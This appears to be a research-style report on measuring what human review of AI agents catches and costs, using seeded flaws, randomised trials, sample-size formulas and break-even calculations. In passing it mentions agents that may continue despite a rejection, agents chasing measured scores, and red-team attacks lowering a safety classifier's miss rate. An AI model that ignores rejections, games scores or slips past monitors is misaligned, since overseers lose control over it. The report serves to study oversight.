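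If the true catch rate is 60%, 100 seeded flaws will usually give an estimate within ten percentage points of it, and 400 will usually give one within five. The seeded flaws must not take effect, so an organisation that puts them in real documents or code needs a register of them and software that removes each one after the reviewer decides. It should also check that a rejection stops the agent. Jarmak recommends passing a real rejection through the whole process, because the agent may be able to continue despite it.

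The catch rate depends heavily on which flaws are planted. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures taken from another company's accounts, but only between 44% and 67% of each of the other kinds. A company could raise its reported catch rate by 20 points or more by planting more of the easy kind, so someone independent should choose the flaws if the result will be published. Real faults from earlier audits are a good source, but the organisation should include those that reviewers caught as well as those they missed, because using only the misses would make reviewers look worse than they are.

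Seeding also makes faults more common, which may make people better at finding them. In the invented organisation, 100 seeded flaws a month would raise the share of faulty tasks only from 4% to 5%. But if a dangerous command normally appears once in 10,000 items, planting 100 such commands a month would make it about a hundred times as common. The organisation can reduce this effect by planting only a few each month and waiting longer for a result.

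Reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect tests with planted flaws to overstate how often reviewers catch flaws in daily work. A leader should treat the measured detection rate as an upper estimate. She can still tell reviewers about the programme. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked more carefully when they felt accountable for their decisions. Reviewers who know that a planted flaw could turn up on any day may catch more real ones, and this benefit should last as long as the tests continue.

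The measure becomes less useful once managers reward reviewers for scoring well on it. Reviewers can do this by learning what planted flaws look like, or by rejecting anything unusual. The organisation can limit the problem by counting wrongly rejected items too, changing the flaws often and not ranking individuals by their results.

If the catch rate is low, the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose could help explain why by showing whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. But people who understand a change well can still overlook a fault in it, so these audits can't replace measuring the catch rate.

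### Randomise review where mistakes can be undone

Audits and seeded flaws measure how reviewers work now. When humans review less, the remaining reviewers may become more alert, staff may write better instructions for the agent, or a later check may catch more. To measure the combined effect, the organisation has to stop some reviews and compare the results.

For a chosen class of tasks, software randomly assigns each one to be reviewed or not. If a manager reviews an alarming task that was assigned to go unreviewed, the analysis should still count it in the unreviewed group. Otherwise the worst tasks would move into the reviewed group and make review look harmful. The blind audit then covers both groups.

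If a lottery exempts only a tenth of the tasks from review, the reviewers' workload hardly changes, so the experiment can't show whether a lighter load makes them more careful. To test that, the organisation would have to randomly assign whole weeks or teams to heavier or lighter loads. This takes longer, because ten teams provide much less information than 10,000 separate tasks.

The organisation can give risky tasks a better chance of review during the experiment, as long as it records the chances. In the earlier example of 1,000 hard changes and 1,000 easy ones, people reviewed 90% of the hard changes and 10% of the easy ones, which made review look harmful. Suppose a lottery had produced those shares instead. Dividing the failures in each group by the chance that a change had of being in that group removes the distortion:

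| Group | Failures in hard changes | Failures in easy changes | Estimate for all 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 36 ÷ 0.9 = 40 | 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4 | 44 (2.2%) |
| Not reviewed | 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 | 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 | 110 (5.5%) |

With this correction, the data correctly show review preventing 66 failures, or 0.033 per review. If reviewers had picked the changes themselves, nobody would know each change's chance of being reviewed, and the correction would be unreliable. A very small chance of going unreviewed also makes the estimate less reliable, because each failure in an unreviewed change then counts many times. Here, each failure in an unreviewed hard change counts as ten.

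If an organisation withdraws review on purpose, some people will suffer failures that a reviewer would have stopped. If the invented organisation left 740 tasks unreviewed, about 18 extra failures would escape. That is hard to justify if it was not planning to review less. But if it was about to cut review anyway, the experiment is the more cautious choice, because going straight to reviewing a random 20% of tasks would add 192 failures every month. The organisation can limit the harm by auditing the trial tasks quickly, undoing the failures it finds and deciding beforehand what result would end the trial. If the work can wait, auditors can check it before it takes effect, though they will then miss any fault that appears only in use.

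These safeguards suit low-stakes work that someone can undo. Results from that work may not apply to high-stakes work, where reviewers are probably more careful and the faults are different. For high-stakes work, the organisation can add a reviewer to a random half of cases, such as large payments, so that no customer has less protection than before. This comparison measures only what the additional reviewer catches, which may be much less than what the original reviewer catches.

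The law may also rule out an unreviewed group. Bodkin and colleagues note that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations, but doesn't specify clearly how well they must understand them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 14 doesn't set a share of outputs that people must review, so organisations may be able to vary it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Local agreements can be more specific, as in Utah's prescription pilot. Where a rule requires a person to check every case, an organisation can still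 vary how long the reviewer spends or how much evidence they see, if each version meets the legal standard.

### How many tasks to audit

An experiment needs enough tasks to distinguish a real difference from luck. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference they expect (80% power). If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two groups, or arms, each arm needs about this many audited tasks:

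n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the two conventions. For the invented organisation, with a catch rate of 60%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Comparison | Failure rates | Audited tasks per arm | Expected failures per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and unreviewed tasks | 1.6% and 4.0% | 740 | 12 and 30 |
| Full review and a random 20% | 1.6% and 3.52% | 1,060 | 17 and 37 |
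| Full review and the riskiest 20% | 1.6% and 2.32% | 5,800 | 93 and 135 |
| The same policies, safest 80% of tasks only | 0.6% and 1.5% | 2,000 | 12 and 30 |
| A rare failure that becomes twice as common | 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |

Testing a policy of reviewing only the riskiest 20% of tasks takes more audits than testing a policy of reviewing a random 20%, because its failure rate is closer to that of full review and the difference is harder to detect. The riskiest tasks are reviewed under both this policy and full review, so auditing them adds only noise to the comparison. If the organisation audits only the tasks that would lose their review, it needs about a third as many audits.

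A small trial that finds no difference proves little. With 200 tasks in each arm, the organisation would miss the increase from 1.6% to 3.52% about three times in four. To show that a cut in review is safe, a leader should state in advance the largest increase she would accept, then check whether the results rule out anything larger.

All these numbers are for tasks that fail independently. If the organisation randomises batches of ten related tasks, and the outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1.9 times as many tasks, or about 2,000 per arm rather than 1,060. Results can also look too certain when the experiment has only a few people. Lijo simulated a trial with 16 workers who did 15 tasks each. When the analysis treated every task as independent, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true answer only 88% of the time.

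If an audit of n tasks finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. With a failure rate of p, the chance of finding no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 tasks with no failures, the upper bound is therefore about 1%, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tasks with no failures. A single failure among the n tasks raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

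This rule can remove the need for a comparison group, because cutting review can't add more failures than the unreviewed tasks contain. If 3,000 unreviewed tasks turn out to contain no failures, then ending review of that kind of task adds at most about one failure per 1,000 reviews withdrawn, again with 95% confidence.

Lijo argues that anyone who says a kind of work needs no review should have clean audits of that work to support the claim. In one of Lijo's examples, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty, and it takes 352 clean audits to show that the rate is that low. Clean audits are weaker evidence when the tasks are related. In Lijo's experiment, an AI model wrote 140 briefs with no errors of its own, which puts its error rate below 2.1% if the briefs count as independent. Lijo calls that generous because the briefs came from only 20 sets of company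 filings. If each set counts only once, the error rate could be as high as 14%.

### Follow the outcomes and measure the delays

Some faults appear only when people use the output, so the organisation should follow each trial task for the same fixed period in both arms, such as 90 days from when the output takes effect. The right length depends on the work. Chan and colleagues note that defects in scientific papers may be found only long after publication. If a trial counts failures as they surface, and half of them surface after the follow-up period ends, rates of 1.6% and 3.52% will look like 0.8% and 1.76%, and the trial will need about twice as many tasks.

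When an agent acts on live systems, a person can notice a fault too late to prevent the damage. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring time-to-review-and-patch, the sum of three delays: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. In OpenAI's September incident, most of the delay came after a person had begun reviewing the run, and an earlier review would have saved three minutes at most. A leader who wants to improve the response therefore needs to measure each delay as well as the total.

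The measure leaves out problems that no monitor flags. Seeded flaws can help, because the organisation knows when it planted each one and can count those that nobody found. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report separately the flags that AI agents resolve without a person. Otherwise, a company could improve its average by taking people out of the process.

### Repeat after changes

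A new model, a new kind of task or a new team of reviewers can change both the base failure rate and the catch rate. Jarmak recommends re-estimating a monitor's error rates whenever the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes, and the same reasoning applies to human review. Testing with seeded flaws is the quickest measurement to repeat, because the organisation doesn't have to wait for real faults to appear.

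Between major changes, a small permanent audit can detect a sudden deterioration. Suppose the invented organisation audits 100 random tasks a month and investigates whenever it finds five or more failures. If its true failure rate is 1.6%, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate jumps to 10%, each monthly audit has about a 98% chance of detecting the change. If the rate only doubles, that chance is about 22%, so the organisation may take several months to find out.

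Reviewers may get worse at catching flaws even if the agent stays the same. Jarmak warns that people who handle only rare anomalies may lose their familiarity with how the system normally behaves. The warning draws on research on industrial plants, and nobody has measured the effect for software agents. If it holds for them, a cut in review could look harmless in a one-month trial but do more damage a year later. An organisation that kept planting flaws for reviewers to find after the cut would then see the share they catch fall.

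### Failures that one organisation can't measure alone

With 10,000 tasks a month, the invented organisation could detect a doubling of its failure rate from 0.5% to 1% in about a month, and from 0.1% to 0.2% in about five months. To detect a doubling from 0.01% to 0.02%, it would have to put every task into the trial for nearly four years and audit 470,000 outputs. By then, it would probably have replaced the agent several times.

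A single organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch a rare failure, because it can plant as many examples as it needs. If its reviewers stop 60% of planted commands that would delete a customer database, ending review would make such losses about 2.5 times as common. But it can't find out how common these losses are now, so it doesn't know whether ending review would add one a year or one a century.

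Only pooled data from many organisations can supply that number. Fifty organisations of this size would finish 500,000 tasks in a month. Auditing every task would be very expensive, but people usually notice when someone deletes a customer database, so failures like that could be counted from reports. Rare failures that are also hard to notice, such as a payment that is slightly wrong, would be much harder to count.

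Pooling works only if the organisations count failures and reviews the same way. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with measures such as subversion incidents, but don't include their oversight retrospectives among them. They also acknowledge that companies may define both defects and human review differently. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standards centre to develop common measures, and outside experts or officials to check what companies report. Their proposal covers companies that develop the most advanced AI, so it would leave out most banks, hospitals and insurers that use agents.

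Organisations that pool their results should each randomise review within their own work and contribute the difference in failure rates between the two arms. Comparing failure rates between organisations would repeat a problem of the field studies, since organisations that review more may also have better agents or easier work. Each organisation should also commit to reporting before it sees its results, because those with the worst failures have the most reason to withdraw.

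## What oversight returns for its cost, and why the figure is missing

An organisation that knows its marginal failure rate must also estimate what each failure costs before it can decide how much review to pay for. One deleted customer database may cost more than a thousand wrong dates in internal reports.

### The value of one review

One review stops a fault with probability q × c, where q is the base failure rate and c is the catch rate. If L is the extra loss when a fault takes effect instead of being sent back for repair, one review prevents an average loss of q × c × L.

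Three costs reduce that benefit. Reviewers wrongly reject a share f of good tasks, and each wrong rejection costs W in needless rework. The reviewer's time costs k, and waiting for her decision costs D. Together:

value of one review = q × c × L − (1 − q) × f × W − k − D

In the invented organisation, q is 4% and c is 60%. Suppose a review costs $15, which pays for ten minutes of someone who costs $90 an hour. If we leave out wrong rejections and delay, review breaks even when an escaped failure costs

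L = k / (q × c) = 15 / (0.04 × 0.6) = $625

Each month, the organisation spends $150,000 on 10,000 reviews and stops 240 faults, or $625 per fault stopped. If its reviewers caught only 13.6% of faults, the rate among Anthropic's testers, the same money would stop about 54, and an escaped failure would have to cost about $2,760 for review to break even.

The return on oversight is the loss that review prevents minus the cost of review, divided by that cost. If each failure that review misses costs $1,000, the organisation gains 60 cents per dollar spent on review when it catches 60% of failures, and loses 64 cents per dollar when it catches 13.6%. So a leader who doesn't know the catch rate may not know whether review makes or loses money.

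The two omitted costs, wrong rejections and waiting, can also raise the break-even loss. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of good tasks at $50 each, and each wait costs $3, it rises from $625 to $850, or from $2,760 to $3,750 at the lower catch rate. The 5% rate is a moderate assumption, since volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused 8% to 14% of harmless requests.

These are averages over all reviews, and a good average can hide reviews that lose money. The risk bands from Meta's statistical model, applied to the same organisation, give a separate break-even loss for each band:

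| Band of tasks, by predicted risk | Extra failures per review withdrawn | Break-even loss per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 0.090 | $167 |
| Next 5% | 0.044 | $340 |
| Next 40% | 0.034 | $441 |
| Safest 50% | 0.007 | $2,029 |

If every failure costs $1,000, reviewing everything saves a net $90,000 a month. But reviewing the safest half costs $75,000 and prevents only about $37,000 in losses. Without those reviews, the net savings would be about $128,000.

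The value of a review also depends on what else would stop the fault. Suppose a permission prompt takes ten seconds to read, which costs 25 cents at the same wage, and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. If reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, prompts break even when a dangerous command would cause a loss of about $1,840. A deleted production database could easily cost more, so prompts can be worth the money even when reviewers miss most dangerous commands. But if Anthropic's classifier has already checked the commands, people add only the six refusals in 1,053 that the classifier missed, and the break-even loss rises to about $44,000.

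### The error rate below which checking does not pay

So far the time per review has been fixed. In Lijo's model, the reviewer chooses how long to check, so she can also choose not to check at all. If finding an existing fault takes κ minutes on average, the first minute of checking finds one with a probability of about q/κ. Each catch saves the downstream cost of an escaped fault, less the cost of repairing it now. The first minute is therefore worth spending only if q is above a break-even error rate:

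break-even error rate = κ / (downstream cost − repair cost)

In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes, an escaped fault leads to a loss of 600 minutes, and a repair takes ten. The break-even error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the agent's error rate is higher, the reviewer keeps checking until the chance that an unfound fault remains falls to 0.85%. For an agent with a 4% error rate, this takes 7.8 minutes per task.

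A reviewer who trusts the agent too much stops checking earlier. Lijo calculates the effect of believing the error rate is a tenth of its true value, for an agent that errs on more than 8.5% of tasks. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes per task on checking and repairs, but the additional escaped faults take up about 46 minutes, usually for whoever has to deal with them. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per task.

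In the invented organisation, where the true rate is 4%, the same reviewer would believe it was 0.4% and check nothing. She would save about 8 minutes per task but cause about 19 minutes of later work. Over 10,000 tasks a month, the net loss would be about 1,800 hours.

Too little trust wastes less time than too much. A reviewer who believes the error rate is ten times its true value wastes seven minutes per task, compared with 33.5 minutes for tenfold over-trust in Lijo's example and 11 in the invented organisation. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes downstream, based on the time values in the reviewer's instructions.

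The model rests on five assumptions. A draft has at most one fault that matters, the chance of finding it follows the exponential detection curve, and repairs always work. The reviewer minimises total expected minutes, including those lost downstream, and decides in advance how long to check. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the formula for checking time no longer held, but over-trust still never improved quality or slowed the work.

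Much of the mathematics comes from Koopman's search theory, as Lijo acknowledges. Koopman worked out how to divide a search among places where a target might be, and the reviewer's problem is the simplest case, with only one place to search. Lijo's contribution is to apply this to AI-assisted work and to calculate the loss from over-trust. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who prepared it with substantial help from Claude and tested its predictions only on Claude models. The 600 minutes are illustrative, since Lijo didn't measure the loss from an escaped fault.

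Lijo also proposes a calculation that needs none of these assumptions. It divides the minutes that a way of working saves per task by the extra faults it lets through per task. The result is the downstream loss per fault, in minutes, that would cancel the saving. For the consultants who used GPT-4 after an overview of prompting, it is 11.5 minutes divided by 0.245 extra wrong answers, or about 47 minutes. Their faster work saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that. If the invented organisation cuts review to a random 20% of tasks, it saves 80,000 minutes and adds 192 failures, or one failure for every 417 minutes saved. At $90 an hour, those 417 minutes are worth $625, the same figure as before.

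### What review costs in time and delay

Some reviews take far longer than ten minutes. Lijo cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, in which experts needed on average 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result. The experts spent those 109 minutes grading, which may differ from an ordinary review. If a review in the invented organisation took 109 minutes, it would cost about $164, and the break-even loss would rise from $625 to about $6,800.

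Review time also limits how much an agent can speed up the work. If a person reviews every GDPval result, the process can't be more than about 3.7 times as fast as an expert working alone, however quickly the agent works. Pistillo and colleagues argue that each further step towards full automation brings a larger speed-up than the last. For example, if an agent spends nine hours on a job and a person then reviews it for one hour, removing the review shortens the job by a tenth. If the agent needs only one hour, removing the review halves the total time. The delay cost D can therefore grow as agents get faster, even if reviewers take no longer than before.

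At the company that set out to double its output, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. He et al. also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than the others from first human review to merging and received about 9% more human comments. They didn't go through more rounds of review, so extra rework probably doesn't explain the delay. AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the adjustment missed.

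Agents also wait for people, for around 80% of interactive session time in Anthropic's study of its own workforce, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Without that wait, sessions would take about a fifth of the time. But not all of it is for review, and an idle agent costs little compared with an idle person. Human attention is scarcer. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that by August 2026, employee-directed agents worked about six times as many hours as the employees. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

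Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. If the whole difference came from removing permission prompts, a developer who costs $720 a day and answers 100 prompts would lose about $180 of output a day. That is $1.80 per prompt, about seven times the cost of spending ten seconds reading it.

The true cost is probably lower, because users chose their mode, and people who adopt new tools early may already produce more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI tools had been nearly two standard deviations more productive than their coworkers before adopting them. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more value. Code commits (saved sets of changes) by Anthropic's engineers rose about fivefold in six months, but NDTV reports a caution in the company's workforce study that more code isn't necessarily better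 code.

The cost of automated review is easier to measure. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested an agent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with AI critics checking its work. Its results show the costs of adding more review:

| Automated review | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
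| Four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Two critics | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics | 65.8% | $0.62 |

A second round costs about $5 for each additional task solved, while going from two rounds to four costs about $32. The differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them. Four critics cost 15 cents less per attempt than four rounds, mainly because the agent can respond to all their feedback in one revision. The critics cost about 14 cents in both cases, so an organisation that counted only their fees would miss the difference. No one seems to have published a similar curve for people reviewing agents' work.

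Better tools could lower the cost of a human review without helping the reviewer find more faults. People using the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested found errors faster but were no more accurate. If an interface halved the $15 cost of a review and left the catch rate at 60%, the break-even loss would fall to about $313. The researchers also found that people became more confident, which could erase the gain if it led them to skip later checks.

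### What an escaped failure costs

The loss from an escaped failure, L, is the least documented part of the calculation. No insurer, auditor or company seems to have published the average loss from an agent's failures, or the losses that human review prevented.

Insurers would be a natural source for the figure, but most have decided for now that they can't insure AI liability and are adding exclusions to their policies, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. A smaller group has started to offer coverage, using methods that have little in common. The article argues that, without independent evaluations of the models, these insurers are pricing uncertainty rather than risk. Exclusions also slow data collection, because insurers record no claims for losses they don't cover.

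Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals reported that their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. This isn't a loss rate, because someone with 1,000 clients could answer yes after a single loss. "Linked to AI" also covers much more than agents, and the article doesn't give the size of the losses.

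Even when an insurer learns of a loss, it may be unable to tell whether a reviewer would have prevented it. Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, notes that agents leave a thin audit trail and may behave differently when given the same task again. An insurer needs better records to know whether a customer with more human review deserves a lower premium.

Cyber insurers faced a similar gap before they had long claims histories, so they began by pricing scenarios. A leader can do the same by estimating the cost of a few plausible failures, such as a wrong payment or a day without a customer database. These estimates give her a range for L to compare with $625, but not a measured average.

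### Why the return remains unknown

Few organisations know their catch rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that comprehensive testing of agents is too expensive for most of the organisations that deploy them, and testing their reviewers would add to the cost. Jarmak notes that nearly all the evidence on oversight in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* predates agents that work for long stretches. Borrowing a catch rate from another setting can be badly misleading. In the experiments by Anthropic and by Hossain and colleagues, people stopped between 13.6% and 75.8% of dangerous or unsafe actions, depending on the experiment and what they saw. The invented organisation's break-even loss would be about $2,760 at the lowest of these rates and $495 at the highest.

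Rare, large losses can also make up most of the average loss. Suppose an escaped failure usually costs the invented organisation $200, but one in 10,000 costs $5 million. The average loss is then about $700, just enough for review to pay for itself. Under full review, about 1,920 failures escape in a year, so the organisation has about an 83% chance of going a year without a large loss. In such a year, its records would show an average loss of $200, and review would look like a waste of money. In a year with one large loss, the average would be about $2,800.

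Chatrath and colleagues allow for this in READY, their testing framework. An organisation can set a target for overall reliability and a limit on tail risk, such as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The framework then looks for the cheapest review policy that meets both. But someone still has to estimate how often the worst cases occur and what they cost.

Some losses fall on outsiders, so an organisation that counts only its own losses may drop a review that is worth doing. Suppose a review is worthwhile whenever a failure would cost more than $625. If a failure costs $1,000 in total but the organisation bears only $400, the review is worthwhile overall but not for the organisation. The reviewer may bear even less of the loss. Jarmak argues that skimming becomes rational, even for a reviewer who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.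 Jarmak also cites an experiment in which people engaged more with the work when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that companies won't always buy too little oversight. In its model, owners pay for verification, which discourages agents from chasing a measured score instead of doing useful work. When all firms verify more, production and wages rise, and each owner earns less from verification than she expected. If the firms share no risk, they buy slightly too much verification. If agents' behaviour also creates a risk that everyone shares, verification has an additional benefit to others, and firms may buy too much or too little. In that case, moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification would help, even where adding verification without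 cutting capacity would not. These results depend on how the model treats wages and risk, so they don't show whether real companies review too little.

Agents also change before anyone can finish measuring them. He and colleagues list three major model releases in about five months, between September 2025 and February 2026. They couldn't separate the models' effects, partly because the company's logs didn't record which model each developer used. The invented organisation would also need about five months to detect a failure rate doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. If a new model halves the base failure rate in the meantime, the break-even loss doubles from $625 to $1,250.

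The necessary data are also split between vendors and customers. A vendor such as Anthropic can count how often users approve an agent's actions, but it usually doesn't know what losses the customer suffers later. The customer knows about some of those losses but may not have detailed approval records. Much of the data that exists is private, including the company data behind He and colleagues' study. Even published figures can be hard to use. In Apollo Research's tests of auto mode with synthetic attacks, improvements cut the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

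Finally, the formula leaves out some of the reasons for review. Code review is a way to pass on knowledge as well as to find defects, according to He and colleagues. A person who regularly reads an agent's changes may be able to repair the system quickly when it breaks, even if she rarely rejects any.

Review may also encourage people to prepare the agent's work more carefully. Suppose that without review, staff in the invented organisation write vaguer instructions and the base failure rate rises from 4% to 5%. Ending review would then add 340 failures a month rather than 240, and the break-even loss would fall from $625 to $441. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for agents.

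Accountability is harder to value. An organisation may want a named person to answer for each large payment, whether or not she catches many errors. Paying for this is reasonable if she can understand the payment and refuse it, but otherwise it mainly gives the organisation someone to blame.

### Does more review always pay?

This would be true if every added review stopped some failures, those failures cost more than the review, and extra reviews left the existing ones just as effective.

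Most added reviews probably stop a few failures, but some do harm. In the clinical audit, for example, reviewers who are right 80% of the time would make Claude Opus 5's most confident answers worse.

The costs often exceed the benefits where failures are rare or minor, as in the safest half of the invented organisation's tasks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the trade-off. Let u be the share of actions that nobody reviews, k the cost of a review and h the expected harm from an unreviewed action. The number β captures how much more harm unreviewed actions do when other actions also go unreviewed, because errors spread from one to the next. The expected cost per action is

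k(1 − u) + h × u × (1 + βu)

If errors don't spread (β is zero), the cheapest policy is to review everything when the harm h is greater than the review cost k, and nothing when it is smaller. If errors do spread, partial review can be cheapest when h is smaller than k. In the paper's examples, an organisation should review about a fifth of actions when the harm is about a third of the review cost, 92% when it is 80% of the cost, and everything when it exceeds the cost.

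The formula therefore supports full review for high-stakes actions, but it assumes that reviewers catch every fault. If they catch 13.6% of faults and errors don't spread, the harm must exceed seven times the review cost for review to be worthwhile.

Extra reviews can also make the others less effective. Anthropic's testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, so adding harmless prompts to a session may lead reviewers to refuse fewer dangerous commands, as well as taking time to read. Where an organisation places its reviews matters too. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) models a task with several stages and selects which to review so as to minimise the combined cost of review and unsatisfactory output. A review soon after another has little new work to check, so it may add almost nothing, while one before an important later stage could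 prevent an error from spreading.

### Is review wasted on good agents?

A good agent has a low base failure rate, so each review finds fewer faults, but review is wasteful only if the loss from each fault is also small enough. With a base failure rate of 0.1%, a catch rate of 60% and a $15 review, the break-even loss is $25,000 per failure. Review would be wasted on most internal reports but could easily be worth its cost for supplier payments of $100,000. Organisations may also give better agents more important work, in which case the loss per failure (L) rises as the base failure rate (q) falls.

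The argument for ending review is stronger if reviewers are less attentive when faults are rare. If they catch only 13.6% of faults, the break-even loss for the same agent is about $110,000. Even then, a leader might do better to improve the review than to end it.

She also has to know that the agent is good at this kind of work. In one part of Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked every line of 20 briefs written by a cheaper model and found nothing to correct. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long. The stronger model made no errors either, so the review did not improve accuracy.

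Lijo concludes that the organisation could have skipped the review. At the prices in the reviewer's instructions, a full check pays for itself only if more than 4.5% of briefs are wrong, and the error rate was below 2.1% if each clean brief counts as independent. But the more cautious method counts sets of filings instead of briefs, and on that count the rate could be as high as 14%, about three times the break-even rate. By Lijo's own rule, skipping the review would require about 67 independent clean audits.
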